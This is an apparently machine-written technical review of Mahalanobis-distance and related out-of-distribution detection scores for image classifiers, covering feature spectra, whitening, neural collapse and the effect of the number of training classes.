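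and the spectral slope, which is the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to $\log \lambda_i$ against the position $i$ in the descending list. With perfectly even features, the first two equal the number of directions and the slope is zero. The table gives examples with three directions.

| Variances | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 2.33 | 1.75 | −0.69 |
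| 100, 10, 1 | 1.22 | 1.11 | −2.30 |
| 10, 10, 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −3.45 |

The last row is more even than the third by participation ratio and effective rank, because two directions share nearly all the variance. But it has the steepest slope in the table, because one direction has almost no variance. Participation ratio and effective rank depend mostly on the largest variances, while the slope is as sensitive to the smallest variances as to the largest. MD amplifies deviations most along the directions with the smallest variances.

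The answer also depends on which covariance matrix one measures. Janiak and colleagues measured the covariance of all features, the within-class scatter (the shared covariance $\Sigma$ that MD inverts), and the between-class scatter, which describes how the class means spread out.

### Why stretching leaves MD unchanged

Suppose we replace every feature vector $h$ by $Ah$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and fit the class means and covariance again. The means become $A\mu_c$ and the shared covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$. The new distance is

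$$(Ah - A\mu_c)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(Ah - A\mu_c) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}A^{\top}(A^{\top})^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A(h-\mu_c)$$

and the matrices $A$ cancel, leaving the original distance. The same argument covers the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), since its second covariance changes in the same way.

Choosing $A = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens the features, which means their within-class variance is 1 in every direction. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Euclidean distance on whitened features is the same as Mahalanobis distance on the original ones.

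Any classifier can be converted into an equivalent one whose within-class features vary equally in every direction, by multiplying the features by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and the head's weights by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The two changes cancel in the logits, so the predictions and logit-based scores stay the same, and so do MD and RMD. Any difference that makes MD work better on one network than another must therefore remain after this whitening. Possible causes include how many standard deviations the OOD images lie from the class means, how heavy the tails are, and how much the classes differ in covariance.

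Estimation error doesn't change this, because the covariance estimated from a sample transforms in the same way as the true one. Its errors therefore have the same effect on MD before and after stretching. The size of these errors depends on the number of features relative to the number of images. *WDiscOOD* (2023), which proposes a detector based on whitened features, estimated MD's means and covariance from 200,000 random training images. If the features were Gaussian, the estimated variances would lie between about 0.88 and 1.13 times their true values for 768 features, and between about 0.81 and 1.21 times for 2,048. With 2,500 images and 768 features, the range would be about 0.2 to 2.4. That error is much more serious, but it would still be the same for even and uneven features.

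Some practical steps do remove the protection:

- **Regularization.** People often add a small constant to every variance so that the matrix is easier to invert. Adding 0.1 to the variances 10, 10 and 0.01 reduces the weight of the weakest direction elevenfold but barely affects the other two.
- **Limited precision.** If some variances are many orders of magnitude smaller than others, rounding errors can spoil the inverse.
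- **Length normalization.** A feature vector's length depends mainly on its high-variance directions, so stretching the features first changes the result of dividing by the length. Normalized MD is therefore only partly protected.

### What uneven spread does to KNN

KNN uses Euclidean distance, in which the directions with the most variance count the most. If the features of a class are Gaussian, the squared Euclidean distance between two of its images has a mean of $2\sum_i\lambda_i$, and its standard deviation, as a fraction of the mean, is

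$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\text{participation ratio}}}$$

The participation ratio is the number of directions that a Euclidean distance effectively averages over. After whitening, it equals the total number of directions.

Uneven spread can make MD much better than Euclidean distance at detecting OOD images. Suppose a class has 768 directions, 20 with a variance of 100 and 748 with a variance of 1, which gives a participation ratio of about 38. If OOD images are shifted by half a standard deviation along each of the 748 weaker directions, the earlier approximation for MD gives an AUROC of 99.9%. The same calculation for Euclidean distance to the class mean gives only 58%, because random variation along the 20 strong directions hides the shift.

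But uneven spread can also help Euclidean distance. If the OOD images are instead shifted by two standard deviations along each of the 20 strong directions, MD has an AUROC of about 92% and Euclidean distance has one of more than 99%. Unevenness harms KNN when the differences that distinguish OOD images lie along low-variance directions, and can help when they lie along high-variance ones.

KNN's weakness comes from having limited training images. Sun and colleagues justify KNN as a density estimate, since an image with close neighbours lies where familiar images are common. Stretching the features divides the density by the same factor everywhere, so the same images remain in the denser regions. With unlimited training images, Euclidean nearest neighbours would therefore rank images the same way before and after stretching. In practice, neighbours in hundreds of dimensions are far apart,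 and the distance to them depends on the shape of the whole class as well as the local density.

### Why MD and KNN part company

On the base augreg ViT, Müller and Hein measured an average FPR of 25.7% for MD and 54.3% for KNN over the five OpenOOD sets. On SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions, the figures were 28.8% and 28.7%. KNN may do worse than MD only on augreg because the augreg features are spread unevenly over directions, while the SigLIP features are spread evenly. Testing this directly would require the covariance spectra of both networks, but Müller and Hein did not report any spectra, and Janiak and colleagues, who did, did not test SigLIP.

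Müller and Hein's results on NINCO test this indirectly. The four scores in the table change one step at a time. Normalized MD removes the feature vector's length, cosine similarity also drops the covariance, and KNN then replaces the single vector per class with individual training images. The figures are FPRs in percent.

| Network | MD | Normalized MD | Cosine | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augreg ViT, large | 24.2 | 28.9 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
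| Augreg ViT, base | 31.3 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| SwinV2, base, ImageNet-21k | 58.2 | 31.3 | 45.9 | 57.2 |
| SigLIP | 36.4 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 98.3 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 65.8 |
| Mean of all 44 networks | 53.8 | 42.9 | 53.1 | 61.5 |

On the base augreg ViT, KNN's FPR is 36.4 points higher than MD's. Normalizing the length accounts for 4.4 of those points, dropping the covariance for 17.7 and switching to individual images for 14.3. On SigLIP, normalization lowers the FPR by 9.0 points, and the other two steps raise it by 1.6 and 7.3. These changes cancel, so MD and KNN have about the same FPR on SigLIP. The changes also nearly cancel on the SwinV2.

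Dropping the covariance means no longer dividing by the variance in each direction, which should change almost nothing if the features of each class already vary equally in all directions. The two augreg ViTs in the table lose more from this step than any of the other 42 networks, while SigLIP and the contrastive ResNet-50 are among the three least affected. Those two were trained by comparing the directions of feature vectors, which may have spread their features more evenly. The third is a small EfficientNetV2 with ordinary training, so contrastive training isn't the only way to get this result. A small effect also doesn't prove that the features are even, because reweighting uneven directions can help with some OOD images and hurt with others.

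The switch to individual images has a different cause. Müller and Hein used the distance to the 1,000th nearest training image. ImageNet-1k has only about 1,300 training images per class, so this distance depends on how tightly packed a class is and how close the neighbouring classes are, as well as how unusual the new image is.

The existing direct measurements don't support the simple explanation. Janiak and colleagues found that networks pretrained on large, varied collections such as ImageNet-21k spread their variance over more directions, both overall and within classes, than networks trained on smaller ones. For the base augreg ViT, dropping the covariance worsens the result by 17.7 points on the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k and by 11.8 on the version trained only on ImageNet-1k. If the finding holds for this model, the covariance should have mattered less on the pretrained version.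 Pretraining may have put more useful information into the low-variance directions while also making the spread more even, in which case evenness alone wouldn't predict how well KNN does.

*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) has more direct evidence about which directions matter for detection. It splits MD on pretrained encoders into parts from the high-variance and low-variance directions. In four settings, the low-variance part alone had the same AUROC as the full distance to three decimals. The high-variance part was no better than chance. With DINOv2, the ViT pretrained without labels, it ranked images in the wrong order, because OOD images projected less onto the high-variance directions than familiar images did.

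The mean cosine distance to the 20 nearest neighbours had an AUROC between 89.5% and 95.7% in three of the settings and 68.8% in the fourth, even though Euclidean distance would be expected to fail on such features. One possible reason is that cosine distance compares directions. If an image's feature vector has an unusually small component along the main directions, it points in a different direction from most others, so it can end up far from its neighbours once its length is set to one.

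MD doesn't always beat KNN on vision transformers. Sun and colleagues tested a base ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and found that KNN had a lower FPR on all four of their OOD sets, averaging 38.0% against 63.2% for MD. On the base augreg ViT, Janiak and colleagues found that MD's FPR over the five OpenOOD sets was only 12 points lower than KNN's (35.7% against 47.7%), compared with the 28.6-point lead that Müller and Hein reported. MD's lead depends on the network and, to some extent, on how researchers prepare the images.

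### Which measurements go with a low error rate?

Janiak and colleagues also looked for properties of the training features that predict how well each Mahalanobis score works. They used published vision transformers from several families: augreg, DeiT3, BEiTv2, EVA-02, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE (a ViT pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images). Besides MD and RMD, they tested the term that RMD subtracts, which is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted without labels.

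RMD's error rate correlated strongly with the shape of the within-class scatter, including how quickly its variances decline. The single Gaussian's error rate correlated mainly with measures of the overall covariance and the between-class scatter. MD's error rate correlated only moderately with individual measures.

Combining two measures worked much better. One was the slope of the within-class spectrum. The other was local intrinsic dimension, which is estimated from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ between an image's features and their $k$ nearest neighbours:

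$$\mathrm{LID}_k = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

When the data vary in many directions around a point, its neighbours all lie at similar distances because there is little room very close to it. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 19. Janiak and colleagues averaged the estimate over the dataset, using between 10 and 100 neighbours.

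They multiplied this average by the absolute value of the slope. Across networks, the product had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MD's FPR, 0.72 with RMD's and 0.74 with the single Gaussian's, so networks with a lower product tended to have fewer false positives. In a summary for general readers, Janiak and colleagues explain that one property counts the directions in which the data vary locally, and the other reflects how strongly a few main directions dominate the variation within each class.

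They interpret the two properties as compensating for each other. When the data vary in few local directions, the classes must be very compact, with a steep slope, for OOD images to stand out. When the data vary in many, the extra directions help separate OOD images, so the slope can be shallower. But this doesn't explain why a low product is best, because these two combinations could give similar products, and the lowest products come from few local directions with a shallow slope.

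The correlation also rests on few networks, since the 2025 version gives detection results for only 15. If these were independent, an observed correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95. Several of them share pretrained weights, so the real uncertainty is larger. Ten spectral measures on three matrices, plus a global and a local estimate of dimension, also make 32 measures and almost 500 possible pairs. Trying even some of these pairs on so few networks could produce a high correlation by chance.

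Whitening the features of every network would make all the slopes, and so all the products, zero without changing a single MD score. The product therefore can't be what determines how well MD works. It might still be a useful indicator if training that produces a shallow slope also tends to separate OOD images from in-distribution ones. Large-scale pretraining could have both effects. Testing the formula on new networks, chosen after it is fixed, would show whether it predicts how well MD works.

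### Splitting the distance into size and stretch

Janiak and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on how much MD varies among familiar images. If the distances of familiar images vary widely, the threshold has to be high to accept 95% of them, and more OOD images get through. They write $\delta$ for an image's deviation from the class mean and factor the distance as

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \, W, \qquad W = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

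where $p_i$ is the share of the squared deviation that lies along direction $i$. They call the first factor size and the second stretch. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, the image at (10, 0) has a squared size of 100 and a stretch of 0.01, which gives a distance of 1. The image at (0, 5) has a squared size of 25 and a stretch of 1, which gives 25.

The log distance is the sum of log size and log stretch, so its variance over familiar images is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. Both variances differed considerably across networks. The covariance was mostly negative, as expected if large deviations tend to lie along high-variance directions, where the stretch is small.

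They then changed one part at a time. Randomly rotating the deviations while keeping the covariance fixed left the size part unchanged but altered the stretch part substantially. Replacing each image's shares $p_i$ with the average shares reduced the stretch part to zero, and changing the eigenvalues while keeping the shares fixed also altered the stretch part. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they would have come out much the same on any features, because a rotation never changes a vector's length and images with the same shares must have the same stretch. They don't show that reducing either part improves detection.

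The split also depends on the choice of coordinates. After whitening, every $\lambda_i$ is 1, so $W$ is 1 for every image and all the variability counts as size, although the distances haven't changed. Only the total variability is a property of the detector. For Gaussian features with 768 directions and a shared covariance, the variance of the log distance would be about 2/768, or 0.0026, however uneven the spectrum. Any excess comes from departures from this model that an uneven spectrum can't cause, such as heavy tails.

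Janiak and colleagues predicted this total from the geometry by combining local intrinsic dimension with the slope and curvature of the spectrum. They computed these quantities while gradually changing the feature lengths, and fitted three coefficients separately for each network. The median rank correlation between the predicted and actual variability was about 0.54, with large differences between networks. That correlation is modest for a formula tested on the data used to fit it.

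### Choosing how much length to remove

The method that came out of this work changes the feature lengths and leaves the directions alone. Each feature vector $z$ becomes

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

so a vector of length $r$ gets the length $r^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$ every vector has length one, as in Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them. For example, with $\beta = 0.5$, lengths of 4 and 16 become 2 and 4. Negative values exaggerate the differences, and values above 1 reverse the order, making the longest vectors the shortest. Since this isn't a linear map, it can change MD even after refitting the covariance.

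The 2025 version predicted $\beta$ with a regression on measurements of the training features. Janiak and colleagues fitted the regression to the best values of $\beta$ on other OOD datasets, so the method needed some OOD data. For each test, they left one OOD dataset out of the fit but kept the network being tested, so the regression could also learn which values suited that network. Over 15 networks, the average FPR was 41.5% for plain MD, 39.2% with full normalization, 37.5% with the predicted $\beta$ and 35.8% with the best $\beta$ for each test, which can be found only by using the OOD images.

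The 2026 version uses only the training features. For each value of $\beta$ on a grid, it computes local intrinsic dimension times the absolute slope. It then averages the products at the two ends of the grid and selects the interior value whose product is furthest from that average. If the products were 10, 14, 13, 9 and 8 for $\beta$ values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the ends would average 9 and the rule would select 0.5. When the curve has no clear turning point, the rule takes the maximum. The table gives the average FPRs in percent.

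| Networks and OOD images | Plain MD | Full normalization | Chosen exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 selected networks, five sets | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| All 21 networks, five sets | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| All 21 networks, NINCO | 46.5 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from full normalization, and choosing the exponent adds less than a point. Over the five sets, the chosen exponent beat both plain MD and full normalization on ten of the 21 networks, tied with the better of the two on four, and did worse than it on seven. On the base and large augreg ViTs with ImageNet-21k pretraining, the chosen exponent avoided nearly all of the three-point loss that full normalization causes. On the large EVA-02, however, it gave an FPR of 40.2%, worse than plain MD (37.0%) and full normalization (37.8%).

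The rule also fits poorly with the finding that inspired it. Across networks, a low product went with fewer errors, but within a network the curve usually rises and then falls, so the rule picks the exponent with the highest product. On some networks the curve has the opposite shape and the rule picks the lowest. The two results don't contradict each other, because a relationship across networks can reverse within each one, but the correlation of 0.85 is no reason to expect the rule to work. Comparing the rule with one fixed exponent, such as 0.5, for every network would show how much the geometry contributes.

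Training features alone may also not be enough to choose the best exponent, because it can depend on the lengths of the OOD features. According to *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, normalization helps when OOD images have different feature lengths from the familiar ones. For DINOv2 with CIFAR-100 as the training set, it raised MD's AUROC from 90.7% to 95.4%. In another setting, where the lengths did not differ this way, it lowered the AUROC from 89.5% to 85.3%.

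## Does the number of training classes matter?

The number of classes matters, but how it affects Mahalanobis distance (MD) detection depends on the network. On near-OOD images, going from 10 classes to 100 gave MD a lead of about three AUROC points over the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with a pretrained vision transformer. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the same change increased how far MD trailed MSP from 4 points to almost 20.

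The number of training classes can affect detection in three ways. The classes seen in pretraining influence which features a network learns. MD measures distance from the means of the final task's classes. And if the total number of images is fixed, more classes mean fewer images per class.

### How many directions the classes need

Two class means lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and $C$ class means span at most $C-1$ directions. This is because their offsets from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero, so any one offset follows from the others. The bound is nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet-1k it is 999, more than the 768 features of a base ViT, so the class means can span the whole feature space.

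Yang and colleagues use a linear model to show why training might discard directions that aren't needed to separate the classes. Each input is $x = ya + s$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the two classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. Training minimizes the classification loss plus a penalty on large weights. Weight on directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving classification, so an optimal network can ignore them. If an OOD input differs from a familiar one only along those directions, both get the same features, and no score based on the features can tell them apart.

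Their fine-tuned ResNet-50s came close to this on six of the eight narrow image collections. With between 4 and 67 training classes, the effective number of directions (a count similar to the participation ratio) was 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes, although the network has 2,048 features. But it was about 62 times the number of classes for photographs of rocks and 13 times for waste, so having few classes doesn't always make a network discard most directions. Yang and colleagues attribute these exceptions to large differences between images of the same class.

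### Does neural collapse destroy the signal?

In the extreme case, neural collapse, only the $C-1$ directions between class means keep any variance. MD divides by the variance in each direction, so small variances alone don't harm it. Detection gets worse if the differences that distinguish OOD images shrink even faster, or if new in-distribution images scatter more than the training images did.

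Yang and colleagues argue that MD fails in this situation, but their argument relies on the small constant that people often add to the variances. Along a direction where familiar images have a variance of 0.000001, adding 0.001 makes a deviation count about a thousand times less.

Training experiments provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues taught the ResNet-50 to predict DINOv2's other features. This made MD more accurate, and the effective number of directions rose in 39 of 40 data splits. For yoga poses, it rose from 4.5 to 47.0. Contrastive training, which pulls each class together, instead raised MD's error rate from 25.6% to 32.0% on images from other domains and from 70.1% to 80.8% on left-out classes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) likewise reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that makes classes more compact, harms OOD detection.

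Collapse may also help. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and found that the average OOD feature vector became more nearly perpendicular to the class means as training went on. If so, OOD images should have little of their length in the main directions of the training features. Their score measures this share:

$$S_{\text{NECO}} = \frac{\lVert Ph\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

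Here $P$ projects the features onto the strongest principal directions. For transformers, they also multiply the score by the largest logit.

On the ResNet-18, NECO had a mean AUROC of 91.3% for CIFAR-10 and 79.4% for CIFAR-100, compared with 85.8% and 67.9% for MD. On a pretrained ViT for ImageNet-1k, NECO led by only one point, 94.1% to 93.1%. These comparisons give NECO an advantage, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of directions separately for each OOD set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) bases another score on the related observation that features move towards the classification head's weight vectors.

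Researchers disagree about what a 2023 paper by Haas and colleagues shows. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as showing that collapsed networks detect OOD images better, while Yang and colleagues cite it as showing that nearly collapsed features make OOD images harder to separate. Collapse could plausibly do both, by making the directions that separate classes cleaner while removing information from the other directions.

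### A thousand classes in 768 dimensions

In full neural collapse, the class means form a simplex, a symmetric arrangement in which the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. A simplex spans $C-1$ dimensions, so Kim and Yoon point out that a ViT with 768 features can't form one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k.

But the class means can come very close. When $C$ is larger than the number of features $D$, the average squared cosine between different means of equal length is at least

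$$\frac{C-D}{D(C-1)}$$

For 1,000 classes and 768 features, this gives a typical cosine of about 0.017, compared with 0.001 for a perfect simplex. Both angles are within about one degree of a right angle. Even with 21,000 classes, the angles would need to differ from a right angle by only about two degrees. Having fewer dimensions than classes hardly affects the angles, but it means the class means can span the whole feature space.

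Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that this shortage explains why NECO needs the largest logit on ImageNet, but their results don't support this well. Including the logit raised the mean AUROC by 2.5 points on the ViT but by 7.0 on a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, more than enough for a simplex.

### More class means, more near misses

MD keeps only the smallest of its $C$ distances, so each additional class adds another mean that an OOD image might land near. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves a similar result for a score that sums a closeness term over all classes. In its Gaussian model, the OOD images centre on a point at distance $\alpha$ from every class mean, while the class means are $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ apart. A familiar image is close to one class mean but farther from all the others than an OOD image typically is. As the number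 of classes grows, the terms for the other classes increasingly offset the familiar image's larger term for its own class.

The number of classes can have a large effect on MD. Suppose the features have 768 directions, with a within-class standard deviation of 1 in each. The class means are at right angles to each other, ten standard deviations from a central point, and the OOD images scatter around that point as widely as a class does around its mean. The smallest squared distance of an OOD image then exceeds that of a familiar image by about $100 - 20m_C$ on average, where $m_C$ is the expected maximum of $C$ standard normal values. $m_C$ is 1.54 for 10 classes, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. MD's AUROC falls from about 89% with 10 classes to 81% with 100 and 74% with 1,000, even though each class stays equally compact and equally far from the centre.

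This alone can't explain why MD falls behind logit-based scores. MaxLogit takes the largest of $C$ logits, so extra classes also give OOD images more chances to get a high score.

### Does pooling more classes steady the covariance?

A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million training images, about four per entry, while each CIFAR dataset has 50,000, about one for every six entries. The CIFAR estimate can still be useful because each image supplies 768 numbers, and the error in the variances depends on the number of images per feature. The table shows the range in which the estimated variances would fall if the features were Gaussian, as multiples of the true variances.

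| Images used | Number of images | Estimated variance ÷ true variance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, all classes | 1,280,000 | 0.95–1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, all classes | 50,000 | 0.77–1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 5,000 | 0.37–1.94 |
| ImageNet-1k, one class | 1,280 | 0.05–3.15 |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 500 | no inverse |

Sharing one covariance matrix makes a large difference, but the accuracy of the shared estimate depends on the total number of images, so adding classes makes it steadier only if that also adds images. Dividing 50,000 images into 100 classes instead of 10 barely changes the accuracy, because estimating 90 more means is equivalent to losing 90 images.

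Estimation error therefore doesn't explain why MD does so much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. It doesn't explain MD's poor results on ImageNet ResNet-50s either, because with 2,048 features and 1.28 million images, the estimated variances would be within about 8% of the true ones.

### Experiments that change the number of classes

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) ran the most controlled experiment, but they tested only MSP and their own score. They drew random subsets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class, and used the same ResNet architecture throughout. MSP's average FPR rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000.

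They then fixed the total at 35,000 images, so the number per class fell from 700 to 35 as the number of classes rose. On plants from iNaturalist, MSP's FPR rose by 56.7 points, compared with 42.3 when the number per class stayed the same. Having fewer images per class hurt, but most of the increase occurred without that change.

MOS sorts the classes into a few broad groups and adds an "others" option to each. An image counts as OOD if the model assigns it to "others" in every group with high confidence. With 700 images per class, MOS's FPR on iNaturalist rose by less than five points as the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000. The difficulty of having many classes therefore depends partly on how a score uses them.

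Huang and Li also reported an early failure of MD on the full 1,000 classes. On a ResNet-101 from the BiT family, trained on ImageNet-1k, MD had a mean AUROC of 62.0%, compared with 79.3% for MSP. Its AUROC on iNaturalist was 46.3%, which is worse than guessing. On textures, however, its FPR was 30 points lower than MSP's. They concluded that methods developed on small datasets scale badly to many classes.

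Later results count against that explanation for MD, because they show that MD can work well with the same 1,000 classes in the final task. Kim and Yoon measured a mean AUROC of 66.5% for plain MD on a ResNet-50, but 87.1% on both a ViT and a Swin transformer. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MD was worse than MSP on a BiT network trained only on ImageNet-1k, but much better on one pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

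Ben Ammar and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the other was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The table gives the AUROCs in percent, which show how the effect of the number of classes depends on the network.

| Network | Training classes | OOD data | MSP | MaxLogit | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
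| ViT | 100 | CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 55.9 |
| ViT | 10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| ViT | 100 | SVHN | 91.3 | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | SVHN | 92.1 | 93.7 | 90.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | SVHN | 77.3 | 77.2 | 80.0 |

All three scores did worse with 100 classes, but MD improved relative to both MSP and MaxLogit in three of the four comparisons. On SVHN, it went from behind MSP to ahead of it on both networks, as one might expect if learning more classes preserves more directions. The exception was near-OOD detection on the ResNet-18, where MD's performance fell sharply.

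Most of that drop probably comes from the feature norm. Plain MD shows the same pattern in Kim and Yoon's results on OpenOOD's ResNet-18s. With the other CIFAR dataset as the out-of-distribution data, it trailed MSP by 0.4 points with 10 training classes and by 22.1 with 100. With length-normalized features, MD was 1.6 points ahead with 10 classes and 1.6 behind with 100.

None of these CIFAR comparisons isolates the effect of the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, its classes cover different subjects, and the near-OOD test set changes as well.

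Two smaller experiments are inconclusive. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that its score, which isn't a Mahalanobis distance, worked well until only two classes remained. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared two classes with three on recordings of brain activity. The energy score did significantly better with two classes on one dataset and with three on another. On a third, no score differed significantly between two classes and three.

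### The profile of distances across classes

MD ignores every distance except the smallest. Kim and Yoon sorted an image's distances to all the classes and found a consistent difference. A familiar image is close to one class mean and much farther from all the others, at roughly equal distances. An OOD image has a less pronounced minimum, so its distances vary less. Their score, MahaVar, adds this variance to MD on length-normalized features:

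$$S_{\text{MahaVar}} = -\min_c \mathrm{MD}_c + \alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c(\mathrm{MD}_c)$$

Neural collapse offers an explanation. If an image lies exactly on its class mean and the other means are all at the same squared distance $q$, the variance of its squared distances to the $C$ class means is $(C-1)q^2/C^2$. The variance is zero for an image equally far from every class mean.

When features are centred and length-normalized and the class means form a simplex, the variance is proportional to the share of the image feature vector's squared length that lies in the span of the class means. NECO measures nearly the same share. Kim and Yoon found that it was larger on average for familiar images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

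This signal should weaken when there are more classes than features. If the class means spread evenly over all 768 directions, familiar and unfamiliar images all get the same variance. The ImageNet results fit this prediction. MahaVar raised the AUROC of normalized MD by 1.2 points on a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, which have more features than classes, but by only 0.3 points on a ViT, which has fewer.

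Three networks with different architectures are weak evidence for a rule about dimensions, though, and the CIFAR results fit that rule less well. The ResNet-18 has 51 features per class on CIFAR-10, far more than any of the ImageNet networks, but MahaVar also gained only 0.3 points there. On CIFAR-100, with five features per class, MahaVar gained 1.1 points.

The signal also depends on many classes at once. When Kim and Yoon used only the gap between the nearest and second-nearest classes on the ResNet-50, tuning set the extra term's weight to zero. The variance alone detected OOD images poorly, with a mean AUROC of 59.9% over the three ImageNet networks. Choosing its weight $\alpha$ also required OOD validation images.

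It isn't clear how much of MahaVar's performance comes from the Mahalanobis weighting, because Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to every variance. The variances of length-normalized features sum to less than one, so on a ResNet-50 they average less than 0.0005. Adding a larger constant brings the score closer to Euclidean distance. Without MahaVar's variance term, Euclidean distance on normalized features had a mean AUROC of 87.4%, against 87.8% for their normalized MD.

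### Classes seen in pretraining

The number of pretraining classes could matter if MD benefits from features that survive fine-tuning, because learning to distinguish 21,000 classes rewards a network for keeping details it could discard with only 1,000. This is an inference. ImageNet-21k has about 21 times as many classes as ImageNet-1k, but it also has 11 times as many images and a wider range of subjects, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

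Other results are mixed. Noisy student training, which adds images but no new classes, made MD worse, which fits the idea that the number of classes matters. But extra fine-tuning of CLIP models on 12,000 classes did little to help MD, and MD did well on the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, which was never trained on more than 1,000 classes.

DINOv2 was trained without class labels. With its frozen features, MD does poorly on left-out classes but not on other domains. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of class-separating structure in the features. Class labels may therefore matter more for near-OOD detection than for far-OOD detection.

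A direct test would be to pretrain the same network twice on the same ImageNet-21k images, once with all the labels and once with the labels merged into about 1,000 broader classes. The labels can be merged this way because they come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. If both networks were then fine-tuned in the same way on ImageNet-1k, any difference in MD's performance would come from the pretraining labels.
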